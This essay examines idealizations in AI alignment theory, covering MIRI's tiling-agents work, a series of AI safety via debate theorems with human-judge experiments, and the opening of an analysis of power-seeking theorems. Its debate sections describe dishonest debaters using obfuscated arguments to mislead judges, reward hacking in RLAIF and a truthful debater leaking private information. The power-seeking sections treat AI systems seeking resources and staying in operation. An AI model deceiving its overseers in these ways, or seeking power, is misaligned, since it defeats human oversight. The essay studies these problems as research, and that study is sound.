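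1. Someone who cannot solve a problem with unlimited computing power cannot solve it with less. This is close to a truth of logic, because any program that works on a small computer would also work on a large one.
2. Nobody knows how to write a program that would be a safe and beneficial superhuman AI, even for an unlimited computer. What is missing must therefore include understanding as well as computing power.
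3. Researchers should acquire that understanding before they build such systems.
4. Looking for unbounded solutions to parts of the problem is a good way to acquire it.

The first step does not imply that theory must come before application. Engineers trained neural networks to recognize faces before anyone could state the rule the networks follow. The trained network is a bounded solution and therefore also an unbounded one, but nobody had to understand it first. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, concede that application has often come before theory. They defend the third step on the grounds that superhuman AI is a safety-critical application, in which a system that passes its tests for unknown reasons may fail disastrously outside them. They want to know precisely what problem the system is meant to solve, and why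 this particular system can be expected to solve it. The second question has to wait until practical designs exist, but theorists can work on the first now.

Chess supports the fourth step, because the programs that worked were still built around Shannon's tree. Suppose that each side always has 35 legal moves. To look eight moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, a program has to examine about 2.3 trillion final positions. Alpha-beta pruning, a later idea, skips branches that cannot affect the choice. If the program considers the best moves first, it needs to examine only about 3 million positions and still chooses a move as good as the full search would. So programmers had a theory-guided way to replace the unlimited search with a limited one, much as McMullin required. They also had an easy test that alignment theorists lack, because they could make two programs play each other and see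 which one won. But chess is only one example, and it was chosen by people who already knew the outcome.

### When everything becomes unlimited

The first step of the argument depends on the unstated condition that the problem stays the same as computing power increases. Chess meets this condition because the board, the rules and the opponent's legal replies are the same however much computing power the player has.

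Alignment problems often include other reasoners. An agent may have to judge a successor it is about to build, or act in a world that contains other computers and the agent itself. A theorist who gives the agent unlimited computing power has to decide which of these also get it, and the decision can change the problem.

Giving unlimited computing power to the agent alone may make the problem too easy, because an agent that can fully simulate its successor never has to trust it.

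Removing every limit can make a problem harder than the real one. Anyone can find out whether a program stops within a thousand steps by running it for a thousand steps. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. A similar difficulty arises with two equally unlimited agents. If one tries to predict the other, the other can work out the prediction and do the opposite, so neither can always succeed. Failure to solve the fully unlimited version of a problem therefore doesn't show that the limited version is unsolvable.

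Soares and Fallenstein discuss the ideal predictor that Ray Solomonoff described in the 1960s, which considers every world that a computer program could generate and favours the simpler ones. No computer program can carry out the predictor's calculation, so a world that contains the predictor is not among those it considers. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's extension of the predictor to an agent that acts, is also absent from the environments it considers. Soares and Fallenstein therefore list as an open problem how an agent should learn about a world that contains it.

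None of this refutes unbounded analysis, but a theorist needs to check that the problem with unlimited computing power is still the original one before citing the first step of the argument. MIRI's best-known case shows why this check matters.

### The tiling-agents problem

Suppose an AI system can rewrite its own code or build a successor, and its designers want every later version to keep the safe goals they gave it. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Tiling agents theory*, describes the subject as the study of agents whose successors closely resemble them, like repeated tiles on a floor. The problem is to describe even one simple agent that approves such a successor for good reasons.

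The obvious unbounded solution is exact simulation. The agent runs the successor's code in every situation, works out all the consequences, and approves the successor if it likes them. But a program that simulates another in full has to be larger than the one it simulates. If an agent has 100 units of memory and needs one for bookkeeping, it can approve a successor of 99 units, which can approve one of 98, and so on until no further successor is possible. Designers expect AI systems to build more capable successors, so approval can't work this way. Exact simulation also doesn't explain how an agent can have good reason to trust something whose decisions it cannot foresee, which is the difficult question people want answered.

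MIRI's researchers responded by adding a requirement that ruled the solution out. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff formulated this requirement in 2013 as the Vingean principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The agent must be unable to predict what its successor will do, and must approve the successor on the basis of its general properties. Similarly, a chess beginner who bets on a grandmaster cannot predict the next move but has excellent reasons to expect a win.

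In the next version, the agent knows the rules of its world and acts only when it has proved, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action will achieve its goal. It considers building a successor that acts only on such proofs from the same axioms. It would like to reason that the successor will act only on a proof, that whatever these axioms prove is true, and that the successor's actions, whatever they turn out to be, will therefore achieve the goal.

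The middle step fails because of a theorem Martin Löb proved in 1955. A consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic can prove "if these axioms prove this statement, then it is true" only for statements it already proves. So the agent cannot rely on the successor's proofs in general. It would have to prove beforehand that each action the successor might take achieves the goal, which is the foresight the Vingean principle was meant to exclude.

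One can give the agent an extra axiom stating that its successor's axioms prove only truths. But the successor then lacks that axiom, and has to build its own successor with still weaker axioms. With 100 extra axioms of this kind, the line lasts for 100 generations. Each generation has weaker axioms than the last, just as each has less memory in the simulation version.

The researchers regarded this as progress, because it exposed something they didn't know how to do even with unlimited proof search. They also allowed that the obstacle might come from the logical set-up and might not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, though he did not prove that any probabilistic agent would trust its successor. Luo and Chua quote a rule from the philosopher John Earman that an effect isn't genuine if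 it disappears when scientists remove the idealizations. By that rule, Löb's obstacle concerns agents that act only on certainty, and one should not expect it to stop self-improving systems in general. But it helped to sharpen the question of how to trust what one can't predict, which does not depend on certainty.

### Ways for the method to go wrong

MIRI's researchers drew up their own list of pitfalls. The most basic is that nobody can run the program, so mistakes that would show up in seconds on a computer can go unnoticed for years. A theorist may use a symbol for something that has no definition. For example, someone could publish an analysis of a chess program that always picks the move with the greatest "ideal goodness", and notice that the term is undefined only when they try to write the code to compute it. The remedy is to require a program that has no undefined parts and would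 run on a large enough computer.

Another pitfall is simplifying away the confusing part of the problem, as exact simulation does. The warning sign is that the paper was too easy to write. The theorist should then state exactly what the idealization left out and require the next attempt to include it.

A subtler mistake is to hide the confusing part in a residual term. An agent that stands outside its environment can be specified clearly if we assume unlimited computing power, but that specification doesn't cover a physical machine that might drop an anvil on its own head. A theorist could say that such a machine maximizes its expected reward plus R, where R is the value of everything its actions do to its own hardware. This doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can compute R even with unlimited computing power.

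People also oversell unbounded solutions when they present them as finished except for routine computation. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 47 years after Shannon's 1950 paper on computer chess, which is good evidence that the remaining work can be hard.

Most of these checks test whether the theorist has understood the problem. They catch an undefined term, or a difficulty that the theorist has left out or disguised. None of them would reveal that a well-defined result about unlimited agents does not hold for limited ones.

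### Which idealizations have gone

Demski and colleagues replace the agent that needs proofs with one that maximizes expected utility. They define an agent as trusting another, which may be its own later self, if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. A set of properties tiles if an agent with those properties trusts its later selves.

Their agents are updateless, meaning they choose the action they would have committed to before they learned anything about their situation. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. It asks you for $10 on heads, and on tails it gives you $100 only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. Once you have seen heads, paying only loses you $10, but before the toss a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45, so an updateless agent pays. Because such agents already keep these commitments, they have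 less reason to rewrite themselves to enforce them.

The first theorem covers an agent that chooses its whole policy at the start. Demski and colleagues assume that rewards depend only on the agent's outward behaviour. For any policy that includes self-modification, there is then another that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in a single calculation, which leaves no later decision for it to trust.

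Demski and colleagues turn to an agent that decides each situation separately. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. For example, it might have to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between, though it is told which press it is making. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks there is less than a one-in-three chance that its other press is green, it will press red, and pressing red twice earns half of the $10 it could have had. The agent could therefore gain by modifying itself to coordinate better. Their second theorem assumes that such failures don't happen. They criticize themselves for this, since the agent then trusts itself because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good. This repeats the residual-term mistake, except that the difficulty is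 hidden in an assumption instead of a symbol.

Their third theorem is better because the agent doesn't know what it will do later, only which decision rule it will follow. It reasons from that rule to the conclusion that no self-modification is strictly better. The theorem still makes two very strong assumptions. Each self-modification may change only one future decision, and the agent must know or overestimate the value of its later choice without knowing what that choice is. Demski and colleagues compare the second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

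An agent is logically omniscient if it knows every consequence of its beliefs. Ordinary probability theory requires this. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in 2016, is the most substantial attempt to do without it. Their algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, like prices in a betting market, and revises them as it computes. Under the older standard of rationality, no bookmaker could construct a set of bets that was certain to take the agent's money, even a bookmaker who knew every logical consequence. Logical induction considers only betting strategies that a computer could carry out reasonably quickly, and requires that none of them make unlimited profits from the market while risking a limited sum. If the digits of π follow no pattern that such a strategy could exploit, the algorithm will learn to give a distant digit about a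 one in ten chance of being 7 until it has had time to calculate it.

Unlike an omniscient reasoner, this algorithm could in principle run on a computer, but it is far too slow to use. Its guarantees also concern the long run, and Demski and colleagues point out that its early beliefs can be almost anything. Nobody can look up how wrong it will be after a day of computing, as one can look up the error of a pendulum formula at 30 degrees. Nearly arbitrary early beliefs are especially bad for an updateless agent, which acts on the beliefs it started with and would be bound by the commitments it made then.

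Logical induction also assigns probabilities to only finitely many statements at any time. A statement listing all of the agent's current beliefs would be longer than any statement it has assigned a probability, so the agent has no useful opinion about its own future states of mind. Sam Eisenstat proposed an extension that supplies such opinions. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few more conditions would be enough for a tiling theorem, but expect the result would still be "woefully unrealistic".

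A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to remove the assumption about the value of later choices. It first allows the agent's estimate of that value to be wrong by some amount ε. No self-modification then looks better than the alternatives by more than ε, so the error does not grow in the course of the proof. Next, the agent faces the same decisions repeatedly and learns from its rewards, and the average error falls to zero.

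If the proof holds up, this is the right way to remove a Galilean idealization, because the result survives and one can follow the error through the argument. Its weakness is that it concerns only the average error. An agent that makes a mistake on rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on never stops making mistakes, but it makes only six in the first 100,000 rounds, and its average error goes to zero. That is acceptable when each mistake loses the agent a little reward. A single permanent change to the agent's goals could be a much more serious mistake, and the agent might get no further rounds in which to learn from it. Demski and colleagues noted a related limit, that an agent cannot learn how good a permanent self-modification is, because it will never have seen all of the consequences.

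The follow-up's main theorem also requires that the agent's choice in one situation carry no information about its choice in another. Suppose that option A yields 0.9 and option B yields 0.8 if the agent's other decision is favourable, and that they yield 0.2 and 0.1 if it is unfavourable. A is better in both cases. But if choosing A is a sign that the other decision will be unfavourable, and choosing B is a sign that it will be favourable, the agent should expect 0.2 from A and 0.8 from B. Such links are probably common when the same procedure makes both decisions. The follow-up includes two ways to avoid the requirement. The agent can settle for less than the best policy, or it can be required to explore its options, which is awkward if those options include permanent changes to itself.

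| Idealization | What theorists put in its place | What remains false |
|---|---|---|
| The agent simulates its successor exactly | It reasons from the successor's decision rule | It must know, or learn by repetition, how well the successor will choose |
| The agent acts only on proof | It maximizes expected utility | Its probabilities have to be coherent in ways that no real reasoner's are |
| The agent knows every consequence of its beliefs | Logical induction | The algorithm is too slow to run, and its early beliefs are unreliable |
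| Each self-modification changes one decision | Nothing yet | Real changes to a program's code can affect all its decisions |

As of 2026, tiling theorists can prove some results about agents that reason with probabilities and learn, but not about any agent that an existing computer could run in practice.

### Galilean or clarifying?

The table looks like the record of a Galilean programme. Theorists have replaced one false assumption after another with something closer to the truth, and Demski and colleagues say they hope to keep making the theorems more realistic. The usual evidence of a programme's purpose, which is the next step its theorists planned and whether anyone took it, also suggests that this one is Galilean.

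Soares and Fallenstein, however, said they wanted to find out what the problem is. MIRI's researchers compared the tiling problem to imagining a cannonball fired around a perfectly round Earth with no air, to understand how a stable orbit is possible. A theorist with this aim isn't claiming that the result is approximately true of a real machine, and doesn't need to prove that it holds under more realistic assumptions. By studying exact simulation, the researchers learned that trust requires more than prediction, and they would have learned this even if nobody had ever restored the limits on computing power.

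The cannonball model serves both purposes. It explains what an orbit is, and it gives a speed of about 7.7 kilometres per second for an orbit 400 kilometres up, roughly the height of the International Space Station. The station orbits a slightly flattened planet through very thin air, but adding these details to the model changes the speed by far less than 1 per cent.

Replacing proof with probability changed the answer to the tiling problem. An agent that insists on proof cannot fully trust an equal, whereas an agent that maximizes expected utility has, under the right assumptions, no reason to modify itself. The question stayed the same, and so did the definition of trust as having no wish to interfere. Demski and colleagues also apply that definition to people who must decide whether to trust an AI system and to AI systems that must let people correct them. By Luo and Chua's looser standard,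 this continuity of concepts counts for something, as it did for singularities. But Penrose's theorem confirmed that singularities form, while the probabilistic models of tiling gave a different result from the proof-based ones.

The best reading is that this research has used unlimited computing power mainly for clarification, and that its theorists have since begun to take on the Galilean task as well. The programme has a fair record at clarification, since researchers can now state precisely a question they could previously describe only vaguely. But Demski and colleagues say that tiling theorems have a long way to go before they can offer significant practical advice. Anyone who cited such a theorem as a reason to expect a real AI system to keep its goals while rewriting itself would be using the idealization for its Galilean purpose, and would need an estimate of how far a limited agent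 departs from the theorem. That estimate takes one line of algebra for the pendulum, but nobody has one for tiling agents with any finite amount of computing.

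## AI safety via debate as a series of removed idealizations

AI debate researchers come closer than tiling theorists to knowing how far real systems depart from their theorems, because they have replaced several false assumptions with explicit conditions and can often calculate what it takes to meet each one.

Debate is a way of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two systems, each trained to win, argue for opposing answers in short statements, after which a human judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. The judge sees only one of the possible lines of argument, but it is one that strong opponents chose. Similarly, a novice at Go cannot evaluate a champion's opening move but can count the score when two champions have finished a game. The proposal depends on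 lying being harder than refuting a lie, and whether that holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

### The 2018 theorem

To analyse debate mathematically, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Alice argues for "yes" and Bob for "no". If both play perfectly, the answer is "yes" exactly when Alice has a first statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a next statement, and so on, until H accepts:

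∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

The theorem is that for any problem in the class PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve, in any amount of time, using memory of at most a fixed power of the question's length. Counting primes is an example. There are six primes below 16. Suppose that Alice says there are seven and, when asked to divide them up, says that four are below 8 and three are from 8 to 15. Bob knows that the second count is wrong and challenges it. Alice then says that two of those three are between 8 and 11, and Bob challenges that. After two more rounds she is defending the claim that 9 is prime, which the judge can check. For numbers of up to 100 digits, the same game takes only 333 rounds.

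The theorem's three main idealizations are that the debaters always make the best possible move, that they have unlimited computing power, and that the judge is a program that never errs. The theorist may even pick a judge to suit the problem. Irving and colleagues described the results as analogies only, and did not expect machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They listed oversimplifications to remove, but these were practical, such as the assumption that a question is short enough to show to the judge. Their one experiment also used a program as judge, which had to recognize a handwritten digit from a few pixels. With six pixels, its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent when two debaters chose which ones to reveal.

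### Limiting what the honest side must compute

To challenge Alice's count of the 100-digit primes, Bob has to know where she is lying, which would take him roughly 10⁵⁰ steps with the best method that Irving and colleagues cite. An honest debater with limited computing power may therefore lose.

In 2020, Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a debater makes a false argument whose flaw neither side can find. Suppose Alice claims that the product of two huge primes is itself prime. She divides the possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. A quick test tells Bob that the number is not prime, so he knows that one of her ten claims is false. To find out which, he would have to factor the number, and much of today's encryption relies on that being too hard. If he guesses a range and Alice divides it into ten again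 each round, his chance of having picked the range with the factor every time after ten rounds is one in 10 billion. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so her strategy takes little computation. Obfuscation also arose unprompted in Barnes's experiments with human debaters.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) set out to remove the assumption of unlimited computing power, which they said limited how widely the original framework applied. In their protocol, Alice writes out the whole argument, Bob points to one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks that step. The honest side needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not depend on the length of the argument.

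This version of debate covers fewer problems than PSPACE, since it works only for those whose solutions people could check step by step if they had enough time. The debaters must also write out every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this can be a serious limitation, because an argument short enough for an AI system to follow may be hopelessly long in a form that a person could judge. Both debaters must also predict accurately how a human would judge any step, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this assumption may overstate what real systems can do.

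They also tried to make the judge more realistic by letting its answers to the same question vary at random, as different people's answers would. Small errors can then accumulate. If an argument rests on 1,000 judgements and Alice misstates the probability of each by a thousandth, the final answer could change completely. The theorem therefore requires a limit, K, on how much the argument amplifies such errors, and the number of human judgements grows with K². With the constants in the published protocol, even K = 1 requires about 20 million answers to the disputed question. A tighter proof could presumably reduce that figure, but a "constant" amount of human judgement need not be small.

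### Flaws that neither side can find

Writing out the full argument rules out obfuscation, but it loses the main attraction of the 2018 game, in which the debaters explored only one path through a huge argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) restores the single path by changing Bob's job. Alice still divides her claim into subclaims, but Bob now assigns a probability to each instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and bets that his figure is too high or too low, and the process repeats until a human judge settles the last one.

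Suppose that exactly one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice can't identify the false one, and if she picks a true one, Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. Her reward depends on the size of his errors, so she gains little from this kind of argument.

An honest Alice has a new difficulty, however. Suppose she has a correct 100-step proof. Bob can claim that exactly one step is wrong and that each step is equally likely to be the wrong one. He then gives every step a 99 per cent chance of being right and the conclusion no chance. He is badly wrong about the conclusion but only slightly wrong about each step, so Alice again has little to bet on. The theorem excludes such cases with a stability condition. An argument is ρ-stable if changing the answer to each subclaim with probability at most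 ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. The 100-step proof has ρ = 100. If a conclusion depends on what most studies found, and two-thirds of them support it, ρ is only about 4.

Without a stable argument, an honest Alice may lose when defending a true claim, but the protocol still protects against a dishonest Alice. The theorem also requires that an honest Alice know the answer to every subclaim that could come up.

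The conclusion also changed, and now concerns an average over many questions and an equilibrium in which Alice settles on a strategy first and Bob finds the best response to it. The conditions are demanding. With ρ = 4 and five levels of subclaims, the theorem guarantees 95 per cent correct answers if stability and Alice's knowledge each fail on no more than about two questions in a million. The extra computing Bob needs grows quickly with the number of subclaims at each level, from a factor of 64 for two subclaims to about a billion for ten. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but not how to find him, because it constructs him from the true answers, which nobody could compute in practice.

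The main theorem in the first preprint was wrong because its definition of stability restricted the probability of each subclaim given the others instead of its overall probability. Three researchers found and fixed the error and became coauthors.

### Three results from 2026

In February, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) showed in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the judge has to read very little of a debate, about 33 bits for a calculation with a billion elementary operations. To get this result, they made the debaters all-powerful again and kept a judge that never errs. This may be a sensible simplification in a study of how much human time debate takes, but it is a step backwards for anyone who expects each theorem to be more realistic than the last.

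Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object to two other idealizations, that the two AI systems are equally able and that one of them is truthful. In their method, a single system has to convince the judge, who spot-checks its work. This can't succeed for every calculation, so they add a condition. In one version, the final answer must stay the same when a small fraction of the human judgements are wrong. In another, the source the judge consults, such as a database, must have a simple algebraic structure.

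The October result is the most successful removal so far. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) allows Bob to object that Alice's argument is too sensitive to single errors, in which case she loses. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he can calculate from the structure of the argument. Suppose Alice says 66 of 99 papers support her, and a majority would settle the question. If her conclusion is false, at least 17 of the 66 must fail to support it, so Bob has at least a 26 per cent chance of picking one of those without knowing which they are. If she claims 50 of 99, a single bad paper would overturn the result, and Bob can object.

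In general, Bob's chance of following a lie from one level to the next is at least 1/ρ, so his chance of following it through d levels is at least ρ⁻ᵈ. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1 in 1,024, and Bob will catch a lie 99 per cent of the time with about 4,700 repetitions. Checking every subclaim, with 99 subclaims per claim, would take 9.5 billion judgements. The guarantee holds for each individual question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. The result therefore no longer needs the earlier restrictions to averages and to one kind of equilibrium, and it requires only the stability condition that was already there.

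Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it can only put questions to the human judge. When the best available argument has sensitivity ρ at every level, such a protocol needs on the order of ρᵈ questions, which in the example is at least about 1,000 for 99 per cent reliability. To get past this limit, theorists would have to assume something about the internal workings of human judgement, and the classical techniques would need something like its source code.

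| Theorem | Idealization removed | What the theorem requires | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, 2018 | – | Unlimited debaters, optimal play, a correct judge | All of PSPACE |
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2023 | Unlimited computing power on the honest side | A complete written argument, debaters who can predict the judge | Problems whose solutions people could check step by step |
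| Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2025 | The complete written argument | A stable argument, an honest side that knows every subanswer | Most questions, on average |
| Chen and colleagues, July 2026 | The second debater | An answer that survives some wrong judgements, or a simply structured source | Calculations that meet either condition |
| Li and colleagues, October 2026 | Guarantees only on average, and only for one kind of equilibrium | A stable argument, an honest side that knows every subanswer | Each question with a stable argument |

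### Debaters who have to learn

These theorems all concern what good strategies can achieve, but real debaters have to learn those strategies and may fail to. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained prover-estimator debaters on reading-comprehension questions about long passages, with stronger language models as the final judge. The debaters settled into strategies that exploited the estimator or conveyed nothing useful. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what debaters can learn in training. They say small scale is not the whole explanation, but that is hard to establish with a one-billion-parameter model and at most 100 rounds of training. They also trained Bob to make accurate estimates, whereas in the theorem he minimizes Alice's winnings.

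Other training results are more encouraging. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF (2026)* trained models on feedback from an AI judge, which may teach a model to please the judge without solving the problem. When the judge was weakened, a critique from a second debater helped, and adding a rebuttal from the first helped more. With both, training with the weakened judge led to nearly the same accuracy as training with the normal judge and a critique alone. But the critic could still easily sway the judge.

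### How good are real judges?

Most of the debate theorems assume a judge who never errs. The 2023 one lets the judge's answers vary at random, but it doesn't allow for systematic mistakes either. Suppose the judge in the October protocol wrongly rejects 1 per cent of true statements. An honest Alice then loses 1 per cent of her debates, while a dishonest one, whom Bob may catch as rarely as once in 1,024 debates, loses about 1.1 per cent, so the two are hard to tell apart. Asking several people each time would help only if their mistakes were independent.

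People's judgements in actual debates are much worse than that. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people. The judges chose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technological development, such as mirror life, before and after reading a debate. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three turns each, with at most 100 words a turn. About half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. In consultancy, where a single AI adviser argued for one of the answers, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

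Debate helped, but the judges were still wrong 42 per cent of the time on a question with two possible answers. These judges had to weigh a whole debate, whereas the judge in the theorems checks one small statement at the end. Humans could be far more accurate on such statements, but these experiments did not measure that accuracy, and the theorems depend on it.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a smaller gain among judges with strong prior opinions about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 per cent, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3 per cent. Language models that imitated the judges' backgrounds and beliefs were more accurate than the human judges, at 78.5 against 70.1 per cent.

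Whether debate helps model judges depends on the set-up. According to Carro and colleagues, Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges who could not see the text. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that debate had no consistent advantage over answering directly when the judge could see everything. In Carro's own experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 78.9, though the drop may be due to chance. Larger panels of model judges did not significantly improve accuracy, as one would expect if the models made the same mistakes.

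*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models (2026)* offers a likely explanation for the mixed results. On programming and logic puzzles, debate beat consultancy for three of five model pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a score that counts right and wrong answers equally, and made no difference for the other two. It helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

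### Is the sequence approaching its target?

The purpose is clearly Galilean. The researchers call the original assumption about computing power too strong, state what replaces it, and list the remaining work. McMullin also asked that theory guide the replacement, and the 2026 work makes it hard to dismiss stability as a patch chosen to rescue a proof. Stability turned out to be equivalent to a quantity that complexity theorists had already studied, and the lower bound shows that no protocol of this type can avoid a penalty when stability is absent. Chen and colleagues needed a closely related condition even without a second debater.

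Mäki would call stability a claim about applicability, since some arguments are stable and others aren't. By assuming stability instead of unlimited computing power, the theorists have replaced a false statement about debaters with a restriction on questions. This is progress, because researchers could in principle measure how stable real arguments are.

The restriction may exclude some of the questions that matter most. Brown-Cohen and colleagues motivated the 2023 protocol with legal contracts, in which a misplaced comma can cost millions. Suppose Alice claims a contract of 1,000 passages contains no harmful one, and supports this by vouching for each passage. A single exception would make her wrong, so ρ is 1,000 and the October protocol saves no work compared with having people read the contract. The opposite claim, that a particular passage is harmful, has ρ = 1 and takes little work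 to check. Alice needs only one stable argument, and for software she might find it in a large set of overlapping tests. But it is often harder to show that something dangerous is absent than that it is present, and overseers usually want to know that it is absent.

Except in the February 2026 paper, Irving and his co-authors have made more realistic assumptions about how much computing the honest side needs. Their assumptions about the judge have changed much less. The 2023 paper listed judge errors on some questions as an open problem, and the later theorems still assume correct answers at the end of the debate. Irving has warned that systematic human bias could defeat the safety argument whatever protocol is chosen.

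Alignment also requires more than correct answers. According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, debate would solve part of the alignment problem if researchers also had good human input, a solution to obfuscated arguments and a guarantee that training explores enough strategies. Even then, the argument that a system's goals are safe applies only where no single mistake is catastrophic. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) identifies a risk that better theorems about honesty would not remove. A debater can answer truthfully and follow all the rules, yet use the transcript to disclose information that it should have kept private.

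## Minimalist idealization and the power-seeking theorems

Debate theorists replace their false assumptions with more realistic ones. Other theorists keep a false assumption because they think correcting it would change nothing important. The best-known example in alignment theory is a group of theorems about whether AI systems will seek power. The first theorem was about agents that always choose optimally, which no real system does. It also gave equal weight to every way of assigning rewards to outcomes, though engineers choose rewards deliberately. If these assumptions are minimalist idealizations, the result should still hold when theorists change them, and it should disappear when theorists remove the factor that supposedly causes it.

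### Difference-makers and minimal models

Strevens (2011), in *Depth*, makes the minimalist claim precise. To explain an event, one starts with a causal story detailed enough to guarantee it, or at least to make it very likely. One then removes every detail that isn't needed to do this, and whatever remains is a difference-maker. Suppose a brick breaks a window. One removes the brick's colour from the story and replaces its exact weight with something vaguer, such as "heavy enough at that speed". The exact weight affected how the glass broke but made no difference to whether it broke.

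On this account, a false assumption is harmless if it distorts only factors that make no difference, like the collisions between molecules in Boyle's law. Strevens gives a more controversial example from economics, where people aren't perfectly rational but in some narrow circumstances come close enough that their lapses make no difference to what economists want to explain. A theorist who assumes a perfectly optimal AI agent could offer the same defence, and we can check it by studying agents that make mistakes.

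The philosopher of physics Robert Batterman developed a different account with Collin Rice to explain why systems made of very different things behave alike. Rice's *Models Don't Decompose That Way* (2019) mentions the lattice gas automaton, a computer model that physicists use to study real fluids although it shares few of their physical details. On Batterman and Rice's account, the model can explain how fluids flow because it and the fluids belong to one universality class, a group of systems that show the same large-scale behaviour despite differing in their details. For some of these classes, physicists can prove which details are irrelevant by redescribing the systems at larger and larger scales until those details drop out.

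On Strevens's account, a power-seeking theorem has to isolate a factor that real AI systems also have, whereas on Batterman's it would be enough to show that the model and the real systems belong to the same class, whatever goes on inside them.

### Falsehoods that are hard to separate out

Rice argues that accounts like Strevens's depend on three assumptions. The first is that people can separate the real system's relevant features from its irrelevant ones. The second is that they can separate the model's accurate parts from its false ones. The third is that the accurate parts correspond to the relevant features, so that the falsehoods distort only what doesn't matter. Rice thinks many of the best scientific models violate these assumptions.

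One of Rice's examples is the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. Physicists assume, among other things, that the molecules' velocities are statistically independent, which lets them describe the velocities with a bell curve. They could not use this mathematics without the assumption, so no accurate part of the model provides the explanation by itself.

Another example is the Hardy-Weinberg model in genetics. If two variants of a gene have frequencies p and q, the three possible pairs have frequencies p², 2pq and q² in every later generation. The model assumes an infinitely large population, so chance never changes the frequencies. But chance affects every real population, and Rice concludes that the model distorts a difference-maker.

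The best reply is that the same factor can make a difference to one phenomenon and none to another. In a population of 10,000 where each variant has a frequency of 50 per cent, chance typically shifts that frequency by about 0.35 percentage points in a generation. This hardly matters when explaining why the three pairs occur in roughly the proportions 1:2:1. But chance will eventually eliminate one of the variants, after about 28,000 generations on average, and to explain that loss a biologist has to treat chance as a core factor. Biologists can discover all this just by comparing the model with one in which the population is finite, without extracting the infinite population from the Hardy-Weinberg mathematics.

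Marc Lange raises a further difficulty in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"* (2022). Belonging to the same universality class seems to be one more feature that a model and its target share, so Batterman and Rice's account risks becoming the kind they reject. *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* defends them by arguing that they want to explain a pattern across many different systems, whereas Lange looks for a link between a model and one particular target.

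An alignment theorist can leave that dispute open, because both accounts require evidence that the result doesn't depend on the false details. But Rice usefully warns that a falsehood can be built so deeply into the mathematics that nobody thinks to vary it, and the power-seeking theorems contain one.

### The theorem of 2021

Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that some intermediate aims would help an agent achieve almost any final goal, so many kinds of intelligent agent are likely to pursue them. The usual examples of such aims are staying in operation and acquiring resources, and the claim is known as the instrumental convergence thesis. Critics replied that people who worry about power-hungry machines are imagining them as human. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) tried to settle the matter mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Others, including Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate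 Soares, Dmitri Gallow and Christian Tarsney, have formalized the thesis differently.

The agent in the model moves between a finite number of states. In each state it chooses an action, which determines the probability of each possible next state. A reward function assigns a reward to each state, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0.9, for example, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. An optimal policy maximizes the expected total of discounted rewards.

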